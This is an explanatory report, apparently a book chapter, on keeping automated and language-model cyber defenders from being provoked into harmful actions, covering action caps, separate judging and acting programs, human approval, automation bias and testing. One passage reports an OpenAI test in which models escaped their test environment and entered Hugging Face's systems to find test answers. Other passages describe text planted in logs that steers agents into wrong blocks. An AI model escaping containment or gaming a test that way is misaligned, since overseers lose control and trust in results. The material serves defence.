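Requiring two signs means missing some real intrusions. If each source independently notices 90% of them, both notice

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

so the defender fails to act on 19% of intrusions instead of 10%. Waiting for the second sign also takes time, and an intruder who can silence one source, for instance by flooding the log server, prevents any automatic response. Marlow could let one sign trigger a mild action and require two for a severe one. If a source goes silent, the defender should alert a person.

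### Separating judgement from action

None of these limits will hold if the program that reads the attacker's text can also change them. The operator can prevent this by splitting the defender into two programs. The first reads the telemetry and requests actions, but can't carry them out. The second holds the firewall password and never reads the logs. It checks each request against the protected list, the cap and the maximum duration, then carries it out or refuses. Text planted in a log may mislead the first program into making a bad request, but it can't make the second ignore a limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, likewise recommends enforcing policies in independent services, which still work if an attacker has subverted the agent's planning.

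The separation has to cover everything the first program can reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can affect without further authorisation. This depends on the agent's passwords and network connections, and on other programs that will act on its behalf. Instructions in the prompt don't reduce it. An agent told never to touch the backups can still delete them if it has a password that works on the backup server.

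The same work cites one organisation that found agents with very narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. A split design can avoid both problems because the judging program can read widely without being able to change anything. However, operators must maintain a second program, which cannot check whether a permitted request is sensible.

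A determined agent may also get past the separation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software OpenAI hosted internally. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the test answers. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off, and the test was meant to measure the models' maximum hacking ability, so a defender is much less likely to behave this way. Still, the program that enforces the separation should be small enough for staff to inspect thoroughly.

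### A working example: PocketAgents

*PocketAgents* puts this separation into practice for language-model defenders. Each agent consists of three files. One contains its instructions, another gives facts about the local network, and the third is a manifest that lists the actions the agent may request and the fields its report must contain. The agent searches the telemetry through a read-only interface, with a limit on the number of searches, and then submits a report. The design has three checks:

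1. The report contains all the required fields in the right format.
2. The manifest allows the requested action.
3. The target appears in the telemetry that the agent retrieved.

The prototype enforces only the first two checks before acting. The researchers made the third check after each run, using the recorded searches. They say that enforcing it in advance would be simple in principle, but that the software would first need a consistent way to identify targets across different records.

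Researchers tested two agents on an emulated company network, against an attack inspired by the ransomware group DarkSide. One agent looked for the server controlling the malware, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. The only action either could request was a network block. Each agent ran three times with each of three models.

| Model | Blocked the attack | Report rejected | Decided not to act |
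|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The 13 successful blocks took effect 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. They confined the intruder to the first machine and prevented any theft. In the other five trials, the intruder infected seven machines and stole four files.

Every block applied to the attacker's server. In one trial, legitimate monitoring traffic and the malware's messages used the same outside address on different ports. The agent specified the malware's port in its block instead of blocking the whole address.

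The strict format allowed an attack to succeed in one trial. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the system did nothing. Accepting an earlier report might have stopped the attack, but could also make the system act on a conclusion the agent had since abandoned.

All 18 trials contained a real attack, and none included planted text meant to mislead the agent. The results therefore show that the format is workable, but they do not measure how often the agents would block an innocent address or how well the checks would limit deliberate deception.

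A misled agent couldn't wipe a server or disable an account, because the manifest doesn't list those actions. But at Marlow it could block the payment provider. Even the third check would allow this, since the provider's address appears in the telemetry every day. The manifest limits searches but not the number of blocks, and the prototype doesn't make blocks expire or exempt shared services.

A misled agent could also report that nothing was wrong, which is always a valid answer. An attacker might get the same result by planting text that disrupts the report's format, or by generating so much traffic that the agent uses up its searches. In the trials, four badly formatted reports let four attacks succeed, and nobody had caused the formatting errors on purpose.

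### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). It mainly covers agents based on language models, whatever work they do.

The agencies say organisations should give an agent the minimum permissions for its task and never broad or unrestricted access. In one of their examples, an agent that installs software patches has permission to write almost anywhere. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

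Many of the agencies' recommendations match the limits described above. They call for lists of forbidden actions, separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, and delegated authority that expires. The system should check permission for each request, since an approval given at start-up may be out of date. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and the agencies recommend running them where they can't write to the logs.

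They want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to undo. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Until security practices and standards mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

The agencies also say that organisations should use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out a language-model agent that can isolate servers or disable accounts. The Australian agency's later advice, from July, is more favourable. It recommends automated responses to incidents, within the limits quoted earlier, and says agentic AI could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders. The two positions are compatible if a narrow, temporary action counts as low-risk, but whether it does depends on the target.

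The guidance is based on the agencies' judgement and invented scenarios, and gives no figures for caps or durations. But published research supports its caution. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems.

### How attackers can exploit the limits

An attacker who has learned the limits, perhaps by response mapping, can plan around them. For example, the attacker could use up the hourly cap at 9:00 by forging alarms about five laptops. When the real intrusion begins on the order server at 9:05, the defender can't isolate anything until 10:00. That gives the intruder 55 minutes, almost twice the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported for 2025.

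Marlow could divide the allowance by type of machine, with three isolations an hour for laptops, one for warehouse computers and one for servers. Forged alarms about laptops then wouldn't leave the server undefended. The worst case is still 2.5 machines on average, but a real outbreak among the laptops would reach the laptop cap sooner. Marlow could also reserve part of each allowance for alarms backed by independent evidence.

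The defender should alert a person before it reaches its limit on isolations, for example when it isolates a second laptop within an hour. Several isolations in quick succession mean either an outbreak or an attempt to provoke the defender, and a person should investigate in either case. While it waits for a response, the defender could take a milder action with its own cap, such as blocking connections between office laptops, which rarely need to contact one another.

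Attackers can also use protected addresses. An attacker who fakes the payment provider's address can't complete a handshake, but may find a real address on the list to work from. If Marlow protects the whole address range of the cloud company that hosts the provider, anyone who rents a server there may be exempt from blocking. Attackers can also trick staff into adding an address. An attacker who controls a computer at a dealer's office could provoke a few blocks with harmless traffic, wait for the dealer to complain, and start the real attack once Marlow has added an exception.

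Marlow should therefore list individual addresses and give each entry an end date. It can limit the exemption to blocks on all traffic from an address, so that the firewall still drops a malicious request from a protected address. Marlow can also decide in advance what each partner may reach. The payment provider needs to contact the web shop but not the warehouse, so the firewall can refuse its traffic to the warehouse without blocking the provider entirely.

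If isolation expires after 30 minutes, malware on the laptop can stay idle until the connection returns and then resume. A scan before release would catch some of these cases. The defender could double the isolation time after each new alarm, but this would also increase the damage from forged alarms. Sending the second alarm about the same machine to a person is safer.

Finally, some limits tighten automatically. Kang and colleagues suggest suspending automatic containment after repeated false positives on the same class of critical machine, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Both are sensible precautions against accidents, but an attacker can set them off with forged alarms, just as an attacker can use forged alarms to make an operator switch automation off. Marlow can make this harder by suspending only the trigger that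 misfired. If forged port scans have discredited the port-scan rule, the defender can stop acting on scans and still isolate a server when other evidence shows malware running on it.

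## Asking a human to confirm

Caps and expiry limit the damage a bad request can do, but they can't show whether a particular request makes sense. A person can sometimes tell, so many operators require human confirmation, meaning that a person must approve a response action before it takes effect. Two looser arrangements are a veto window, in which someone can stop an action before it happens, and a review afterwards, in which someone decides whether the action should stand.

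### Before the action or after it

When approval is required, the defender prepares the action, waits for a person to approve it, and does nothing if nobody answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a pattern that existing products share, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Approval suits actions that are damaging when wrong and hard to undo, such as wiping a machine or changing a permanent firewall rule.

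With a veto window, the defender acts unless someone objects, instead of waiting for approval. Marlow's defender might announce that it will disable a salesperson's account in five minutes, then do so unless an analyst objects. This suits cases where a short delay does little harm but doing nothing all night would be worse than acting by mistake. Only an analyst or the salesperson's manager should be able to veto, because an intruder using the salesperson's account could object from it.

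Review afterwards suits quick, temporary actions such as a ten-minute block, which would lose most of their value if they had to wait for confirmation. The reviewer can end the action early or extend it, but can't recover the orders Marlow lost in the meantime. Dykstra makes a similar distinction for a cyber-defence agent, which may temporarily contain a threat right away but needs an operator to confirm lasting policy changes.

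### What a person adds

People know things about their organisation that aren't in the defender's data. A security manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* had a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like theft, and the model had no information showing that staff had scheduled them. Marlow could prevent many such mistakes by giving its defender the backup timetable and the maintenance calendar, but some of what its staff know won't be written down anywhere.

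A reviewer can also collect evidence from outside the telemetry. If the payment provider appears to be scanning Marlow's ports, an analyst can phone the provider to check, because an attacker who can forge the provider's packets probably can't also answer its phone.

The delay is useful too, because some induced responses only help the attacker if they happen at the right moment. The eBay bidder who locks out a rival needs the lock in the last minutes of the auction, and a ten-minute review would make it too late. Delay also makes response mapping harder. The ten-test search for Marlow's threshold takes ten minutes when blocks are automatic, but if every block needs approval, the attacker has to wait for an analyst each time, and the analyst sees a series of odd requests.

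The delay also helps real intruders, who take less than half an hour on average to reach a second machine. Security staff disagree about which risk is worse. In the same interviews, one analyst thought acting late was riskier than a model's mistakes, since an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky. The answer may depend on the account.

### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

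Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the software didn't flag.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, a randomised trial of Microsoft's agent for sorting suspicious emails. Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 outside security analysts. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 52 worked without the agent, and another of 56 saw its verdicts and reasons. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue, a "not malicious" verdict with a plausible reason on one malicious email and a "malicious" verdict on one harmless email.

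| Planted mistake | Analysts who got it wrong without the agent | Analysts who got it wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email called harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless email called malicious | 48% | 54% |

The false reassurance nearly tripled the miss rate, even though the analysts knew that about 5% of such verdicts were wrong. The difference in the second row is small enough to be chance. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts.

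The second row matters more for induced responses, and is less reassuring than that conclusion. If each "malicious" judgement had led to a block, the analysts would have approved about half of the planted wrong blocks, with or without the agent. That may overstate the problem, because the trial awarded four points for spotting a malicious email and only one for clearing a harmless one, which encouraged analysts to call doubtful emails malicious.

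Bono also argues that analysts needn't review emails the agent considers harmless, since they mostly agree with it anyway. This would save a lot of time. But the analysts who saw the false reassurance still caught 54% of those emails, and nobody would have caught any if the agent had closed them automatically. An email's writer may also be trying to mislead the agent, so it may make mistakes more often than it did in testing.

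Medical studies vary widely in how much wrong AI suggestions mislead people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and made the opposite change in 29. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

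The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 7% includes cases where the AI was right. Still, deciding first may have helped. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its answer.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, and that the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent where experts did work that matched their real jobs. Bono's trial is a partial exception, since its subjects were professionals doing a familiar task for performance pay. Training doesn't eliminate the bias. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received flawed suggestions still did significantly worse.

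### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of it. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

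An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that checker, and the testers were working in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences, whereas an analyst at Marlow would know that a mistake could stop the company's orders. But the low stakes don't as easily explain the decline within a session, because they stayed the same throughout.

Many users turn off confirmation requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for confirmation.

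### When the reviewer reads the same false story

Confirmation adds little if whatever fooled the defender also fools the reviewer. A false diagnosis planted in a log, like those that Pasquini and colleagues tested, can easily fool both. A reviewer who checks the log will find the errors that the attacker caused, and may not see that the attacker also wrote the explanation for them. One interviewee in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* observed that language models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 58 non-experts in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* and found that help from a language model improved results overall, but that people accepted confident answers more readily whether or not they were right.

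Asking the agent for a longer explanation is therefore unlikely to help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Marlow's reviewer would find it hard to check the claim "the provider's server is attacking us", but could check "the provider's server completed a connection at 12:04 and sent this request" with one look at the firewall's record.

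### Three analysts and 200 requests

Suppose Marlow has three analysts on duty and each review takes four minutes. Together they can handle

3 × 60 / 4 = 45 requests an hour

If an attacker triggers 200 requests at once, 155 are still undecided after an hour, and clearing all 200 takes almost four and a half hours. To finish within the hour, Marlow would need 14 analysts, or its three analysts would have to spend only 54 seconds on each request.

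Reviewers make more mistakes when they hurry, and also when they have too many requests to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% and allowed the rest automatically. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the exact figures mean little, but the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that the effect is real.

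Most of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* wanted language models to lean towards false alarms, and one reasoned that people could do the final check. This reduces missed attacks as long as staff have time to check the alerts, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to fill the queue.

Marlow can make the queue harder to fill by grouping requests that rest on the same evidence. If 190 of the 200 come from the port-scan rule, an analyst can decide once whether to suspend that rule. The software shouldn't let anyone approve all 190 with one click, since one mistake could then approve 190 wrong actions. It should also show the highest-stakes requests first, regardless of when they arrived, and keep one analyst free for requests backed by independent evidence.

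### When time runs out

The operator has to decide in advance what happens to the 155 undecided requests. If the defender acts on them, an attacker who wants disruption only needs to send more requests than the staff can review, and the rest go through as if Marlow had no confirmation rule. If the defender drops them, a full queue helps an intruder, because the request to isolate the intruder's machine may expire with the others.

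Suppose that one of the 200 requests concerns a real intruder, who will do $400,000 of damage if nobody acts, and that each wrong isolation costs $20,000. The analysts take the requests in random order and decide 45 of them correctly. The request about the real intruder has a 155 in 200 chance of being among those left over.

| Default when time runs out | What goes wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
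| Act | About 154 needless isolations | $3.1 million |
| Do not act | A 77.5% chance of missing the intruder | $310,000 |

Not acting is ten times cheaper here, even if an isolation an hour late would still stop the intruder. On a quiet night the answer can be the opposite. With a single unanswered request, acting is cheaper if the chance that it is genuine exceeds

20,000 / (20,000 + 400,000) ≈ 4.8%

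If Marlow acted by default only when the queue was short, an intruder could fill the queue to stop it from acting. A safer default is to block connections between office computers, the same milder, capped action that suits a suspected outbreak. This limits the disruption an attacker can cause and still obstructs an intruder. The defender should also alert a manager outside the queue whenever a request expires.

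A veto window has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Three analysts can each finish one review in a five-minute window, so if the defender announces four actions at once, at least one goes ahead without review. At three in the morning, when Marlow's only analyst is asleep, they all do.

### What the reviewer needs to see

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They asked 80 volunteers, each using one of four displays, to approve or refuse 12 requests from an office agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the file contains invoice details that the user had told the agent not to share.

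| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

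Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from organising it better is uncertain, since after statistical adjustment the last display could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse than the one before it. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The volunteers weren't security analysts, and none of the tasks involved defending a network.

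For a network defender, the display should cover four things: the raw evidence, who could have written it, what the action will affect, and how to undo it. If Marlow's defender wants to block the payment provider for 24 hours, the analyst might see this:

- **Evidence:** 50 packets to closed ports within a minute, with no completed connection.
- **Who could have written it:** anyone who can send forged packets.
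- **What it affects:** every card payment in the web shop.
- **How to undo it:** delete the firewall rule, which takes a minute. Customers who gave up in the meantime may not return.

An analyst who reads the second and third lines will almost certainly refuse, but the same analyst might well approve if the screen showed only "Block hostile scanner?"

Ordinary code should fill in these lines from the firewall's records, the table of triggers and a list of what each system does. If the agent wrote them, an attacker who misled the agent could also falsify the display. Hossain and colleagues follow the same principle, using a separate recorder that never relies on the agent's account of its actions. Their design also shows missing evidence as missing, and checks again if the details change after approval. Without this second check, an analyst might approve a ten-minute block and get a permanent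 one.

The display can also leave out the agent's recommendation. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool for investigating alerts, shows analysts evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. Another option is to delay the recommendation, but the tool avoids this because experienced analysts may then distrust good advice.

Warnings about particular cases may help as well. In a trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a display that showed ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation. Doctors who saw it scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The traffic light was based on the average rating from three different language models. In security work, the same planted text could mislead all three, so a light based on who could have written the evidence would be harder for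 an attacker to manipulate.

Refusing should be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If Marlow's analysts must write a paragraph to refuse a request but can approve it with one click, they will probably approve too many.

### The case for asking rarely

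If a system asks a human to approve every action, critics are right that confirmation is too slow against fast attacks and soon becomes a formality. These objections are much weaker if the operator requires approval only for a few disruptive actions that are hard to reverse.

Most of these actions, such as wiping a laptop that is already isolated, are not urgent. The hard cases, such as isolating the order server or disabling an administrator's account, are both disruptive and urgent. For these, Marlow needs someone on call who can answer within minutes, and a narrow, temporary action the defender may take while it waits.

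Asking less often also gives people a better chance of paying attention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent refuse 3% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently reading them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its own data is some of the best evidence against routine approval.

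An operator can check whether approval has become a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse or edit a request. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks even if a reviewer approves them. High agreement alone is ambiguous. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant in a working security operations centre and found that analysts reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports. That could reflect good output, careless checking or some of each.

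When requests are rare, however, reviewers get little practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests having staff regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotating them between duties. At Marlow, analysts could investigate a few alerts each week without seeing the defender's conclusions.

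## Testing, monitoring and undoing

Marlow won't know whether its limits and approval rules work until it tries them. It can test them safely by giving the defender authority in stages and requiring a measurement before each step.

### Four stages

| Stage | What the defender may do | What Marlow measures before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Record the action it would have taken | Staff investigate at least 40 of these actions, and the share that was justified clears the break-even threshold |
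| Recommend | Propose actions to an analyst | Analysts approve nearly all genuine proposals, and refuse at least 18 of 20 wrong ones that a manager planted |
| Act on low-value machines | Take temporary actions on office laptops | A test for induced responses stays within the damage limit, and staff reverse every action on time |
| Widen | Add one action or one type of machine at a time | The same test again, after each addition and each major update |

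*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* defines each level of autonomy by which tools an agent may use to read data, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it cannot bypass. Marlow could define its stages the same way, so that moving up a stage means changing permissions and not just expectations.

Suppose that 30 of the 40 isolations in the first stage would have been justified. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, but even 60% is far above the 10% break-even threshold for isolating a machine. This is good evidence about accidental mistakes but almost none about provoked ones, because an attacker gains nothing by triggering a defender that only records what it would have done. Observation also doesn't reveal side effects, such as blocked customers who keep retrying and set off more alarms.

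The planted proposals in the second stage check that the analysts aren't simply agreeing with the defender.

Outsiders can probe the defender in the third stage. An attacker who learns how to get a laptop isolated may be able to use the same trigger against a server once Marlow widens the defender's authority, so the defender should need stronger evidence to act against more important targets.

### Testing for induced responses

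In a test for induced responses, the tester tries to set off the defender and do as much damage as possible through the defender's actions. A defender can do badly on this test even if it does very well on an ordinary penetration test, where the tester tries to break in without setting it off.

The tester should have only what an outsider would have, such as a customer account, staff email addresses and a connection from a dealer's guest wifi. Marlow gives the tester its table of triggers, so that the test doesn't depend on finding them by luck, and a fixed amount of time for each row. If an attacker might control a machine inside the network, a second round should test that case. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can drop, delay, replay and invent telemetry, and those four capabilities make a good checklist for the second round.

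The test needs written permission, an agreed time window and someone who can halt it. Most of it should run on a copy of the network. Packets with the payment provider's address in the sender field shouldn't leave that copy, because any replies would go to a company that hasn't agreed to take part. The analysts on duty shouldn't know about the live part, or Marlow can't measure how long they take to notice.

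The main measures are the share of response actions the tester could trigger, the largest outage the tester caused, and how long staff took to notice and reverse it. Here are invented results for Marlow, which will tolerate at most $50,000 of damage from one provoked incident.

| Response action | Could the tester cause it? | Largest outage | Time to notice | Time to reverse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
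| Block an address for ten minutes | Yes, from guest wifi | One dealer's office | Nobody noticed | Ended by itself after 10 minutes | $140 |
| Lock an account | Yes, with usernames | 40 sales accounts | 35 minutes | 25 minutes | $10,000 |
| Isolate an office laptop | Yes, with an emailed file | 5 laptops | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | $25,000 |
| Isolate the warehouse terminal | Yes, with an emailed file | 1 terminal | 4 minutes | 50 minutes | $180,000 |
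| Block the payment provider | No, it is on the protected list | None | – | – | – |
| Disable an account after a suspicious login | No, this needs a password | None | – | – | – |

The tester caused four of the six actions, or 67%, but that share matters less than the largest outage. If Marlow requires approval before the defender isolates the terminal, an outsider can still cause half the actions, but the worst result falls from $180,000 to $25,000.

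The terminal's isolation should have expired after 30 minutes, but it didn't because the terminal ran an older version of the software and couldn't receive the release order while it was cut off. Marlow would never have found this fault by reading its rules. Somebody had to go to the warehouse and reset the terminal by hand.

Based on these results, Marlow should keep the address block and the laptop isolation automatic and require approval for the terminal. The account lock is within the limit but still worth replacing, because slowing down logins would stop most password guessing without locking out 40 salespeople. The two failures are weaker evidence than the four successes, because a tester who failed to cause an action in one day may have missed something that an attacker would find in a month.

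A final run should combine both kinds of test. The tester sets off enough laptop alarms to use up the hourly cap, then simulates an intrusion on the order server. If the defender no longer responds to the intrusion, the cap should be split up.

### Evidence linkage and invalidation latency

Dykstra proposes two further things to probe, which concern whether the organisation still knows why its defender acts as it does.

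**Evidence linkage** measures whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence that someone can inspect, to stated assumptions and to a responsible person. Suppose the defender blocked an address, and the record contains three claims. The claim that the address probed 50 ports can be traced to the packet log. The claim that the address doesn't belong to a partner can be traced to the partner list, which the purchasing manager maintains. The claim that the owner of the address sent the probes has no supporting evidence, because no handshake took place, and it is the claim that an attacker would have faked.

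**Invalidation latency** is the time a system takes to detect that something it relied on is no longer true. To measure it, an auditor deliberately makes a change, and Dykstra suggests software updates, configuration drift, changed permissions, missing telemetry and altered prompts. At 10:00, an auditor at Marlow might stop the log feed that records completed handshakes. If the defender keeps blocking addresses as though it still had that information, and an analyst notices at 14:20, the latency is 4 hours and 20 minutes. A better system would report the missing feed within a minute or two and suspend the blocks that depend on it.

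Dykstra gives no measured values for either probe and says such measures are hard to put into practice. Counting claims, for example, is partly a matter of judgement. Latency is easier to measure and probably more useful to start with.

### What existing benchmarks score

A product's benchmark scores are a poor substitute for this work. Most benchmarks for automated defence measure how well the defender stops an attack, and the few that also penalise the disruption it causes do so crudely.

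In the CAGE 2 simulator, the defender loses 0.1 points per turn for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server, according to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025). The defender also loses 1 point for restoring a machine. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalty as one time step of service disruption. The score therefore counts some of the harm a defender causes, but the penalty is the same for restoring a spare laptop as for restoring a server that everyone uses. Mujtaba and colleagues add a separate availability score, which rewards the defender for preventing or repairing attacks on critical servers but doesn't subtract downtime caused by the defender's own actions.

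In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, the standard attacker's reward includes all the defender's penalties except the one for restoring machines, so the attacker gains nothing by tricking the defender into a needless restore. Putting that penalty back would be a small change, and the attacker might then learn in training to trigger the defender's responses without anyone having to think of the tricks first.

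The newer CAGE 4 adds simulated users and deducts points from the defender when those users lose work or can't reach services. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the defender also loses one point for each restore, a penalty missing from the benchmark's published reward tables. This penalty made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers use as references, and 40.3 of the 50.9 points separating KEEP from the other. The function that should break the score down by machine fails with an error. Readers therefore can't tell from a published total how much of the users' trouble came from the defender and how much from the attacker.

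The scores are also noisy. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation between its episodes to that randomness. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries on the leaderboard. Scores depend heavily on the attacker, too. In *Trident* (2026), a retrained version of KEEP scored −202 against the default attacker and −2,084 against a stronger one. Even the stronger attacker was trying to break in rather than provoke the defender.

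Other evaluations leave out disruption altogether. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues trained defenders that could only place and remove decoys, with no penalty for harm to users. In Begimher, Leo and colleagues' *SIR-Bench* (2026), a language-model agent investigated 794 security cases. It recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, mistaking the rest for real incidents. The benchmark scores only investigations and verdicts, so these mistakes have no effect on the machines involved.

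*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) comes closest to scoring the harm that attackers can induce a defender to cause. It gives a language-model agent 15 steps to deal with an intrusion that starts with a phishing email and progresses towards data theft. The agent can read logs, emails and alerts, and it can isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Every scenario contains text planted to mislead the agent. Barnes ran four models, current in January 2026, through 40 episodes each.

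| Model | Episodes with a wrong action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against innocent targets as well. The two models with the fewest wrong actions got the lowest rewards. A correct action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, so by this measure acting pays whenever the chance of being right is above

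0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 33%

Capping the penalties makes it even easier for an agent to earn an acceptable reward. Barnes warns that reward alone isn't enough to decide whether to deploy an agent, and these results support that warning.

It isn't clear how many of the wrong actions the attacker caused. Barnes counts an action as steered if it names something that appeared only in the planted text. Text that fitted the situation was the most effective, and it steered actions 15% to 25% of the time, so ordinary overreaction probably caused many of the errors. Runs without planted text would have shown how many.

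The FARLAND simulator includes attackers that manipulate what the defender observes, according to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. None of these evaluations reports the largest outage an outsider could cause or how long staff would need to reverse it, so an operator who wants those figures has to run the test.

### Signs that someone is using the defender

The same workshop paper recommends measuring where a defender acts and which actions it takes, not just its average reward. These measurements are also useful once the defender is live, because an attacker who provokes it tends to leave a pattern in its actions.

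**Bursts from easily forged triggers.** Marlow's port-scan rule normally fires ten times a month. If the alarms were independent, the chance of three or more in a given hour would be about one in two million. Real scans do come in clusters, for instance when a new worm appears, so a burst doesn't prove that someone is provoking the defender. A burst is more suspicious if anyone could forge the evidence behind it.

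When automated actions concentrate on important services, an attacker may be manipulating the defender. Suppose ten of Marlow's 200 computers are critical. If isolations fell at random, the chance that at least three out of four would hit critical machines is about one in 2,000. Genuine intruders also target important machines, so staff should check whether any evidence came from a source an outsider couldn't write to.

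An attacker who has practised response mapping may have set off the same trigger once, days earlier, against an unimportant target. If someone locks a new customer account and then tries to log in every few minutes until the lock ends, that looks much more like timing the lock than forgetting a password. Marlow should keep its records long enough to search back several weeks when a burst occurs.

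Activity after an automated response can also help operators tell a real intrusion from an attempt to provoke an outage. A real intruder who loses one machine usually tries another way in, whereas someone who wanted the outage may stop, or repeat the trigger just as the block expires.

### Stopping and undoing

When staff suspect that someone is provoking the defender, they need a quick way to stop it from acting. The stop control should block new actions but leave detection running, and staff should be able to apply it to a single trigger, a single action or all actions.

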